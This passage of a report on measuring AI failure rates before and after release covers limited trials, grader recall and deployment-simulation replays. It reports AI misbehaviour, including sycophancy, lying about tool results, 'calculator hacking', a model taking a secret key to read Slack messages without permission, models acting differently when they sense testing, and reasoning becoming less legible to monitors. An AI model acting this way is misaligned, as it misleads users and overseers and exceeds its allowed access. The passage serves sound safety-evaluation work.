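Attackers also look for contexts in which the model fails and then make those contexts more common. For example, a strange phrase might defeat the model's safeguards half the time but occur by chance in only one query in 10 billion. It would cause about one failure every four weeks after release. If someone published the phrase and it spread to one query in 100,000, it would cause 25,000 failures a week. W would then be 100,000, and the corrected bound on the failure rate would be 15%, which is too high to be useful. Even a random sample of the public would not have helped, because the attack did not exist during the trial.

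Other situations arise only at certain times. A four-week trial has about a one in thirteen chance of including a particular week of the year, whether it has a hundred users or a million. Koopman's examples for cars include Halloween, the first day of school and road closures for foot races. A chatbot may face unusual requests during an election, before a tax deadline or after an earthquake. The developer can ask testers to try such requests early, but testers can only imitate the events they think of.

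The product may change at release. The GPT-5.6 preview was limited to Codex and the API, so it left out any tool available only in ChatGPT. If the public uses a new tool in 2% of queries and that tool has not been tested separately, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is at least 2%. Similarly, Koopman (2025) argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update to a car may invalidate earlier experience.

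Some failures require a large number of users. Suppose two people's agents sometimes leak private information when they negotiate with each other. The public in the running example has 10,000 times as many users as the cohort but 100 million times as many possible pairs. If meetings are proportional to the number of pairs, a leak that occurs 1,000 times a week after release would be expected 0.00004 times in the trial. A failure that involves only one user and is equally frequent after release would be expected 0.4 times. The agents of colleagues in the cohort may meet more often than those of strangers, so the real gap could be smaller. A large release can also overwhelm the people who deal with failures. Koopman warns that a power cut could leave many robotaxis needing remote assistance at once, a load that a small trial would never put on the staff.

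Finally, a model might behave better when its input suggests that someone is watching. If so, the trial would not show how the model behaves when it sees no sign of being watched, as would often happen after full release. A limited release is harder to recognise than an artificial test because its users are real, but the model could still recognise it from unusually close monitoring, the absence of hostile requests, or a system prompt that mentions a preview. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the system prompt, tools and visible monitoring the same in both releases.

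### Random and selected cohorts

A developer with an existing product can choose the cohort by lottery among current users. Each country, language and type of user then appears roughly in proportion to its share of the public, and the rule of three needs no correction for the mix of users at that time. Participation must be compulsory in some sense, because if only enthusiasts accept an invitation, the cohort is no longer a random sample. Even a perfectly random cohort won't encounter later attacks, events at other times of year, tools added at release or effects of scale.

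A selected cohort, such as trusted companies or security professionals, can give detailed reports and is less likely to cause harm. It may use the model more heavily in the fields the developer worries about. But a record without failures applies to the cohort's own mix of uses, and the developer needs to know W before extending the bound to anyone else.

The developer can include more people from a group known to be at risk. Suppose the group makes up 1% of the public, and the model fails once in 100,000 queries from the group and never elsewhere. A random cohort of 10,000 would include about 100 of these people. The developer could instead recruit 2,000 of them and choose the other 8,000 users at random from the rest of the public.

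| | 100 from the group | 2,000 from the group |
|---|---|---|
| Queries from the group | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| Chance of seeing at least one failure | 18% | 98% |
| Expected failures during the trial | 0.2 | 4 |
| Upper bound within the group after a clean trial | 150 per million | 7.5 per million |
| Upper bound for the public after a clean trial | 1.5 per million | 1.9 per million |

The bound within the group falls to a twentieth of its previous value, while the bound for the public rises by less than a quarter because the other users send fewer queries. The main drawback is that twenty times as many failures occur during the trial, all of them among people the developer already believed to be vulnerable. That may be acceptable when the failure is a badly formatted answer, but not when it is encouragement of self-harm. Using role-playing testers would be safer in that case, though less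 realistic.

The developer must also weight the results. Dividing the four failures by the group's 400,000 queries and multiplying by the group's 1% share of the public gives the true rate for the public, one in 10 million. Without weighting, four failures in 2 million queries would give a rate of two per million.

When nobody knows how common a context will be, Bishop and Povyakalo suggest setting a minimum number of tests for every rare context, a form of oversampling that needs fewer tests. In the running example, bringing 1,000 rare contexts up to 200 queries each would take at most 200,000 extra queries, a tenth of the trial. If all queries ended without a failure, the bound for the public would stay at 1.5 per million as long as each of those contexts made up no more than one in 10,000 queries after release and no other context's share grew. However, the developer would have to list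 the 1,000 contexts in advance.

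## Failures that happen but are not noticed

A failure is useful evidence only if somebody recognises it. Suppose a model tells a user to mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas. The developer may learn of this from the user or through its own review. For review to catch it, the developer must keep a record of the exchange and select it for review. A reviewer, often an automated one, must then flag the answer, and whoever checks the flag must agree that the answer is harmful. The running example has so far assumed that somebody notices every failure.

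Records are often incomplete. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often OpenAI's models misbehave, but only conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It also left out temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex and every conversation with an attached file. If a model regularly misread attached medical records, the estimated rates would not include those errors.

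User reports reveal only some of the failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. This share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, partly because some users do not report content they were looking for. Similarly, someone who persuades a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon has no reason to report it.

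Suppose the developer reviews a random share r of all exposures, and the review recognises a share s of the failures among them. This second share is the *recall*. Each failure then comes to the developer's attention with probability rs, so n exposures provide only as much evidence as n·r·s perfectly observed ones. By the rule of three, the upper bound after an apparently clean trial is

3/(n·r·s)

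If r and s are both 0.5, three out of four failures go unnoticed, and the bound in the running example rises from 1.5 to 6 per million.

| Share reviewed | Recall | Chance of noticing a one-in-a-million failure | Upper bound per million queries if nobody notices a failure | Failures per week after release at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 86% | 1.5 | 7,500 |
| 100% | 50% | 63% | 3 | 15,000 |
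| 50% | 50% | 39% | 6 | 30,000 |
| 10% | 50% | 9.5% | 30 | 150,000 |
| 1% | 90% | 1.8% | 167 | 830,000 |

Reviewing all the traffic instead of half lowers the bound as much as doubling the cohort would, without putting more users at risk. User reports help less. If users report one failure in twenty, independently of the review, the share of failures the developer notices rises only from 25% to 29%.

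Weak review raises the bound less when failures come in bursts. With r and s at 0.5 and bursts of ten, the developer would notice at least one failure in 94% of bursts, and the bound would be 16 per million, compared with 15 for perfect review. But this assumes that each failure is detected independently, and a reviewer who misses one of ten nearly identical answers may well miss them all.

The formula also hides differences between kinds of failure. A recall of 50% might mean that the review catches every violent answer but no bad financial advice. A trial with no detected failures would then put an upper bound of 1.5 per million on the rate of violent answers, but no bound on the rate of bad financial advice.

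### False flags and the second review

Few companies can have people read 2 million queries, so the first reviewer is usually an *AI grader*, a language model that checks each exchange for a given failure. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless exchanges that it wrongly flags. At a rate of 0.1%, the grader would wrongly flag about 2,000 exchanges in the running example's trial, which contains only two real failures. Even if it caught both, only about one flag in a thousand would be real.

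A second stage of review has to reject 99.9% of the false flags just to leave as many real failures as false ones. It must also keep the real failures, because the recalls of the two stages multiply. If the first stage catches 90% of failures and the second accepts 80% of those, the overall recall is 72%. A second AI grader may struggle to be this selective, especially if it uses the same language model as the first, because it receives only the exchanges that the first flagged as harmful.

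A limited release may be the developer's last chance to have people check every flag. At three minutes per flag, people can read 2,000 flags from a small cohort in 100 hours. After the full release, the same grader would produce 5 million false flags a week, which would take more than 6,000 full-time reviewers to check.

The right sensitivity for a grader depends on its purpose. Dobi and colleagues want to measure how common violations are, so they adjust their grader to produce as few false positives as possible while keeping recall acceptable. They calculate that if one item in 1,000 breaks the rules, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. A developer looking for the first case of a grave failure should accept more false flags, as long as people have time to read them, because each one takes a few minutes to check and a missed failure may have been the only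 warning.

### Turning flagged rates into true rates

If a failure is common, the developer can estimate its rate without checking every flag. Let a be the grader's false-positive rate. The share of exchanges it flags is then

flagged share = s·p + a·(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which its two authors published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (flagged share − a) / (s − a)

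For example, suppose a grader with a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags 0.6% of exchanges. Subtracting the false-positive rate leaves 0.5%, and dividing that by 0.499 (the recall minus the false-positive rate) gives a true rate of about 1%. The uncorrected figure is about 40% too low.

The developer has to estimate s and a from examples that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that accounts for the error in these estimates. In one of its examples, about 200 labelled answers are enough to estimate a model's accuracy with an interval 10 percentage points wide. That may be adequate for comparing exam results, but it is far too wide for estimating the rate of a one-in-a-million failure.

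With a recall of 50%, the running example's trial would produce about 2,001 flags, only one of them real. The number of false flags would vary by about 45 either way by chance, so the total couldn't reveal the one real failure. Even if the developer knew the false-positive rate exactly, a count of 2,000 flags would only put an upper bound of about 75 per million on the failure rate. If people checked every flag and correctly found no failure, the bound would be 3 per million.

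Uncertainty about the false-positive rate makes the result much less reliable. Suppose the grader flags 10 of 10,000 exchanges that people judged harmless. The 95% interval for its false-positive rate is 0.05% to 0.18%. At the low end, about half of the 2,000 flags would be real, which implies roughly 1,000 failures per million. At the high end, the formula gives a negative failure rate. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) also points out this limitation.

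Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate, but applies the correction if, among other triggers, the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. If a failure occurs once in a million exchanges, a grader could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless exchange in 10 million and stay below that limit. By the rule of three, confirming this would take 30 million harmless examples with no false flags.

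### How well AI graders do

A grader can flag nothing even when failures have occurred. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated grader passed all 100 simulated conversations in one batch, but a person who read them confirmed 23 defects. In another batch, the grader caught two of nine recurring problems. Zhang and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction cannot recover missed failures when the grader flags nothing. If the recall is known, zero flags still give the bound 3/(n·r·s), but here the recall was close to zero, which makes the bound very loose.

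The AI grader had flagged many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. None of these notes led to a failed check, because the check used only crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. Zhang and colleagues chose to include many difficult conversations, so the exact recall may not apply elsewhere. But a developer should test every step from a harmful answer to a human decision, since even a good grader doesn't help if nobody acts on its findings.

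When harm is rare, a grader can have high accuracy and still miss many harmful responses. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compares a grader based on GPT-5 with human labels, using Microsoft data on four kinds of harm in 1,250 prompts and the model's responses. On the responses, the grader was right in 93.4% of 5,000 decisions, but only 2.9% of the decisions concerned something harmful, so a grader that called everything safe would have been right 97% of the time. The GPT-5 grader caught 48% of the harmful cases and missed 76. It also raised 233 false flags, so only 23% of its flags were correct. On the users' prompts, it caught 92% of the harmful cases, perhaps because harmful requests are easier to recognise than harmful details in a long explanation.

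The false-positive rate on responses was about 4.8%, which would mean 96,000 false flags in the running example. The real number would probably be lower, since annotators wrote the prompts to cover harmful topics and most ordinary queries are unrelated to them.

Results also look better when the test set contains many failures. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) reports 92.4% agreement between a grader and one human annotator on 2,959 labels for psychological risk factors. These factors are rare, so the researchers selected responses to include enough of them, and they warn that the figure does not describe accuracy across all conversations.

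### Why recall is uncertain

People can look for missed failures by reading a random sample of what the grader has cleared. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), reviewers read 4,800 conversations that an AI model had labelled non-toxic and found four toxic ones (0.083%, 95% interval 0.023% to 0.213%). The paper reports this as a false-negative rate, but it is the share of cleared conversations that were toxic. The share of toxic conversations that the model missed could be far higher.

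Such an audit reveals almost nothing about rarer failures. If reviewers read 4,800 cleared queries from the running example and found no failures, up to one in 1,600 of the cleared queries could still be a failure, or about 1,250 in the whole trial. A one-in-a-million fault would be expected to occur only twice in that trial. To collect 30 natural examples of such a fault and see how many the grader catches, reviewers would have to read about 30 million queries.

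Developers therefore test graders on known failures or plant invented ones in the logs. If a grader finds all of 30 planted failures, developers can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of failures, but only of failures like the planted ones. In OpenAI's study, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample, but they describe their evidence for the audit's sensitivity as limited.

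A new kind of failure may be harder to recognise. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI graders were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. A grader may also miss more failures if the new model writes differently. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that small changes, such as in the style of the answers, could raise the share of harmful answers a grader missed by up to 24 percentage points, enough to lower a recall of 90% to 66%. Williams and colleagues add that detecting deception often depends on reading the model's reasoning, which future models may make less legible or learn to obscure.

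A grader's accuracy on one model's answers may not predict its accuracy on the next model's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared graders on two models' answers to exam questions. It used a measure called J, the recall minus the false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.53 with the first model's answers and 0.18 with the second's. In one comparison, applying the same Rogan–Gladen correction for grader error to both models made the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence. The graders were judging correctness, not safety, but a developer takes the same risk by using error rates from an old model's logs to correct a new model's results.

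Researchers sometimes have to assume that a grader's error rates hold for types of cases on which they were not measured. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a grader to compare reviewers' comments on scientific papers and corrected its results with error rates from 70 positive and 94 negative examples. The paper applied these rates to 65,704 pairs of comments, including a type of pair that the examples did not cover. It calls the assumption that the rates hold for that type plausible but untested.

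Comparing the findings of two independent reviewers can help estimate how many defects both missed. Zhang and colleagues had two people label the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. If each person's chance of spotting a defect was unrelated to the other's, the estimated total is 15 × 9/8, or about 17, which suggests that the second person caught about half. This method, which ecologists use to count animals, underestimates the total if some defects are hard for everyone to see.

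### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A small user test gave OpenAI a favourable result for an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, but the company withdrew the update days after release. The fault was *sycophancy*, a tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

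Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the update, and automated evaluations also generally looked good. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI's release process did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive results, and it went ahead with the release.

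The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began returning everyone to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

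The small test probably had enough exposures, because a fault that became clear within two days of full release was presumably common enough to appear in a few hundred answers. But the test measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Its recall for sycophancy was close to zero, so the bound 3/(n·r·s) would have been useless at any n. Adding more users would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the update.

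The training made this problem worse. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The A/B test used the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval would also do well in the test. OpenAI could have found this weakness by running the same test on a deliberately flattering model. If that model had also received good ratings, OpenAI would have known that the test could not detect sycophancy.

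The share of failures that a grader misses can be measured directly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested a grader for inappropriate agreement on 299 answers that three people had labelled. The grader caught all 131 answers that the majority considered sycophantic, so by the rule of three it misses at most about 2.3% of such cases. Because 44% of the answers were sycophantic, the test is suitable for a common failure but can't show how the grader would perform on a rare one.

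OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In 2025, its work on emotional reliance was not yet part of that process either. By the release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, emotional reliance was one of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked. Their grader found it in 32 of every 100,000 responses after release. At that rate, the cohort in the running example would encounter about 640 cases in four weeks.

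## Replaying recorded conversations before release

The rate of 32 cases of emotional reliance per 100,000 responses comes from GPT-5.4's public use, so users had already read those answers. Williams and colleagues also tried to predict such rates without showing the new model's answers to any user. In their method, *deployment simulation*, developers take conversations that people had with an older model, remove its last reply and have the new model answer instead. For emotional reliance they predicted 10.6 cases per 100,000, a third of the actual rate, though most of their other predictions were closer.

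### How a replay works

The developer starts by drawing user messages at random from recent traffic. For each one, it keeps the *prefix*, which is the conversation up to and including that message, and discards the rest. Suppose someone asked the old model three questions about a tax form and the draw falls on the third. The prefix then contains all three questions and the old model's first two answers. The new model answers the third question in a copy of the product made as realistic as possible, and the user never receives the answer.

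An automated audit next searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the developer's list. The developer adds any that matter, writes grading instructions for each kind on the list and then freezes the instructions. For each kind, the share of new answers that a grader flags is the forecast rate. If the developer releases the model, the same graders label a sample of real conversations, and the developer compares the real rate with the forecast. If the instructions weren't frozen, a difference between the two rates might only reflect a changed definition.

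Replay lets the developer test the new model on many queries at no risk to users. In the running example, if the public already sends 5 billion queries a week to the previous model, the developer can match the four-week trial's 2 million queries by replaying one in 2,500 from a single week. A one-in-a-million failure would still occur twice on average, but nobody would act on the harmful answers. To raise the chance of seeing it to 95%, the developer would replay another million queries instead of extending the trial by two weeks. Replay requires computing power, because one model has to write every answer and another has to grade it.

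The replayed queries also come from far more people. Two million random queries from 100 million equally active users would come from about 1.98 million different people, compared with 10,000 in the cohort, so correlation between queries from the same user hardly matters. With a ρ of 0.05, the live trial had a 63% chance of missing a one-in-a-million failure. A faithful replay of the same size would have about a 13.5% chance, as if all queries were independent. Failures that spread through a shared prompt would still cluster.

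### The test on four GPT-5 models

Williams and colleagues tested the method on the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4 after its release, and about 200,000 were with each of the other models. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

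The study compared replay with two simpler methods. The first uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts," which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave and cover nine of the content categories. The second assumes that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as its predecessor.

Replay predicted the direction of large changes well. In 13 cases, the frequency of one of the nine content categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the right direction in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in seven. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties, because neither model had produced any extremist content on them. Replay's one miss was predicting that sexual content would fall with GPT-5.2, when it actually rose by two thirds. With small changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts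 in 16.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold for its predicted rates. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000. Individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied widely.

| Misbehaviour per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
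|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Overall, replay was no better than assuming the old rates would continue. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how surprising the actual count would be if the forecast were right, so errors on common misbehaviour weigh most. Replay gained a great deal by correctly predicting that lying about tools would triple. It lost about as much on fabricated facts, because it predicted the rate would halve and the rate rose instead. Its further loss on calculator hacking made its average score the worse of the two.

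Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but a developer learns only after release which rates changed. Before release, the developer can see which forecasts differ from the old rates. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed by at least 1.5-fold. Five of those rates then moved in the predicted direction, while the rates of harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking moved the opposite way. Comparing the new model's replay with a replay of the old model, as in the test of direction, works better because some of the bias affects both replays.

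### Preregistration and later corrections

Researchers who know the outcome can adjust a forecast until it fits. To prevent this, Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts, hypotheses and scoring rule on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the replay more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts without changing the hypotheses or tests. The public had been using GPT-5.4 for weeks by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so they made the new forecasts without knowing the results.

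After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. An error in their code had made the challenging prompts look less accurate than they were. They had also entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a poor guide to GPT-5.4. With that number corrected, replay went from being slightly more accurate than the old rates, on average, to slightly less accurate.

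Each p-value below is the probability of an average lead at least as large as the one observed if replay were no better than the other method.

| Version | Better than old rates | p | Better than challenging prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but blind | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

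Both corrections made replay look worse, so the team is unlikely to have chosen them to favor the method. But Williams and colleagues say the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because the corrections came after the outcomes. The forecasts from before the release did not beat either method by a statistically significant margin.

### The threshold for new kinds of failure

The team also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour above a certain rate. They checked this on about 700,000 responses from the second and third weeks after release. The threshold below is therefore for a search of live traffic, but it would be the same for a replay of the same size.

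Besides assuming that the audit would find any new kind with at least ten occurrences, they allowed for up to ten new kinds and a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. If θ is the rate of one kind and N the number of responses, the threshold is the rate at which

P(fewer than 10 occurrences) = Σ C(N, k) θ^k (1 − θ)^(N−k) = 0.005

where k runs from 0 to 9 and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of N. The solution is an expected count, Nθ, of 20.0. The threshold is therefore

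θ = 20.0 / 700,000 = 2.86 per 100,000

or one in 35,000. At the running example's 5 billion queries a week, a failure just below the threshold would occur almost 143,000 times a week.

The result depends on several assumptions. The responses must be a random sample of the use in question, failures must be independent, there must be no more than ten new kinds, and the audit must never miss a kind that occurs ten times. Relaxing them one at a time gives these thresholds:

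| Assumption | Threshold per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|
| As registered | 2.9 |
| Up to 100 new kinds | 3.4 |
| The audit needs 20 occurrences | 4.8 |
| The audit recognises half the occurrences and needs ten of those | 5.7 |
| Failures in the sample come in bursts of ten | 7.6 |
| The audit cannot recognise this kind of failure | No threshold |

Perfect recall is the most doubtful assumption. The main evidence for it comes from a later test, in which the team ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1. The audit found *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser tool for arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. This was the only significant new misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT across these releases, and it was fairly common.

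A test of OpenAI's monitor for coding agents is less reassuring. The monitor rates severity from 0 to 4, and human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, describes a test in which researchers removed the description of one kind of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions. Without the description, the monitor still rated 95% of level-3 cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half of them at 3. OpenAI was developing further stages of review to catch the rest.

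OpenAI's announcement gives a different limit: replay can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would occur once, on average, in 200,000 replays. This limit is almost six times lower than the threshold of one in 35,000, mainly because it applies to measuring known failures rather than discovering new ones. A grader instructed to look for a specific failure can count a single case, while the audit has to recognise a pattern that nobody has described.

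Neither limit is close to one in a million. The audit would need 20 million responses to discover new failures that rare under the registered rules. That is only 0.4% of a week's public traffic in the running example, so a developer with enough computing power could generate them. Williams and colleagues also suggest replaying risky conversations more often and correcting for the bias this introduces, a form of the targeted sampling covered in the next section.

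### Why forecasts miss

A forecast can be wrong because the replay doesn't behave like the real product or because users' requests have changed. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. A perfect replay would reproduce GPT-5.4's real rates, so any gap beyond chance must come from the replay. They then measured the effect of changed requests by comparing this result with GPT-5.4's replay on GPT-5.2's conversations.

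The largest errors came from the replay itself. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated the replayed answers differently from the live product, and says it has since fixed this.

Replay was least accurate for calculator hacking, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. In 200,000 replays, a developer would have found three or four cases instead of 70. If replay is equally bad at reproducing some unknown failure, 2 million replays provide only as much evidence as about 95,000 live queries, and the upper bound on the failure rate after finding no failures rises from 1.5 to 31 per million. A developer can check for such errors before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the results with its known failure rates. This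 check may miss errors that affect only the new model.

Changed requests mattered less, but all four models were similar. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well replay would work for a model with quite new abilities. They sampled conversations from long periods to cover seasonal variation, but later concluded that the most recent conversations might be better. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, although system prompt changes may explain some of this.

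### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replay is harder with an agent that edits files and runs commands. The files have usually changed since the original task, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to produce the tools' responses. They gave it the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services.

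They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. A judge, also a language model, received a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulation 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with them, which is close to chance. This result applies only to this judge, and a better one might be able to tell the endings apart.

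OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra, on the 54,000 internal tasks mentioned in the first section. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra, compared with 73 when GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the same tasks. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 comparisons. In one flagged case, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking the user. Neither model received a flag at the highest level, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of such actions is one in 18,000 tasks if the monitor misses nothing.

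However, OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning, called its *chain of thought*, is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. The monitor used that reasoning to detect misbehaviour, so part of the apparent improvement may come from failures the monitor missed. If it caught half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, the two models misbehaved about equally often.

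### Whether the model can tell

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and replayed conversations contain few signs that they are tests. Williams and colleagues compared real GPT-5.2 conversations, replays and conventional tests on three measures, including *metagaming*, their term for reasoning about the oversight process.

| Measure | Real conversations | Replays | Conventional tests |
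|---|---|---|---|
| A separate call to GPT-5.2 classifies the exchange as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model's reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

Conventional tests often have an obvious format, such as an exam question. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

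The replays of coding tasks with Astra were less convincing. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks. Several models had produced the originals, so OpenAI considers the judge's choices a better guide to realism than these rates. The judge took Astra's simulated endings for real ones 42.6% of the time. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

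### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private records, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had three GPT-5 models each write a new final answer in 100,000 of these conversations. The average error with WildChat was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time.

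Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference was not statistically significant.

WildChat is much less useful for agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models and found errors about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour closely tied to agents' work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Even so, old requests can reveal a new failure. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a similar rate to its real use, although the conversations were more than a year older than the model. But finding no failures in 100,000 conversations rules out only rates above about three per 100,000.

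### What a live cohort adds

A replay ends after one answer, so it does not show what the user would have done next. If the new model slowly draws someone into a delusion over twenty messages, replaying the twentieth does not show that process, because the old model wrote the earlier answers. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but those experiments were preliminary. Replay provides no exposures for harm that builds up in a person over weeks, while the running example's cohort provides 10,000. Only live use can show how people change their requests once they discover what a new model can do.

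A live cohort can also check the replay's forecast before the full release. Suppose the developer in the running example had forecast calculator hacking at 1.7 per 100,000 queries and the true rate was 35.2. The cohort sends about 71,000 queries a day, so the developer would expect about one case on the first day and find about 25. The same check would not work for a one-in-a-million failure, because the cohort is too small to reveal even a doubled rate.

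## Forecasting and targeted sampling beyond the observed cases

In a live trial or a replay, the developer usually sees one answer to each query and records whether it was harmful. If a query produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, that one answer will almost certainly be harmless, so the query will look the same in the log as one that never fails. But if 50,000 people send it after release, about five will get a harmful answer. A query's *elicitation probability* is the probability that the model's answer to it is harmful. The failure rate is the average elicitation probability of all the queries people send, so a developer who can measure these probabilities can learn about the failure rate even from a sample without failures.

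In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed that testing one answer per request can miss many harmful responses. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 tries at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

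Asking every query 10,000 times takes a lot of compute, but if the failure consists of particular words, researchers can calculate its probability directly. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a given sentence gives the chance that the model's answer begins with that sentence. This takes only one calculation, even if the chance is one in a billion. However, the calculation leaves out the many other wordings in which the model could give the same harmful information.

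### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used elicitation probabilities to forecast failures among far more queries than they had tested. They first convert each elicitation probability q into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln q)

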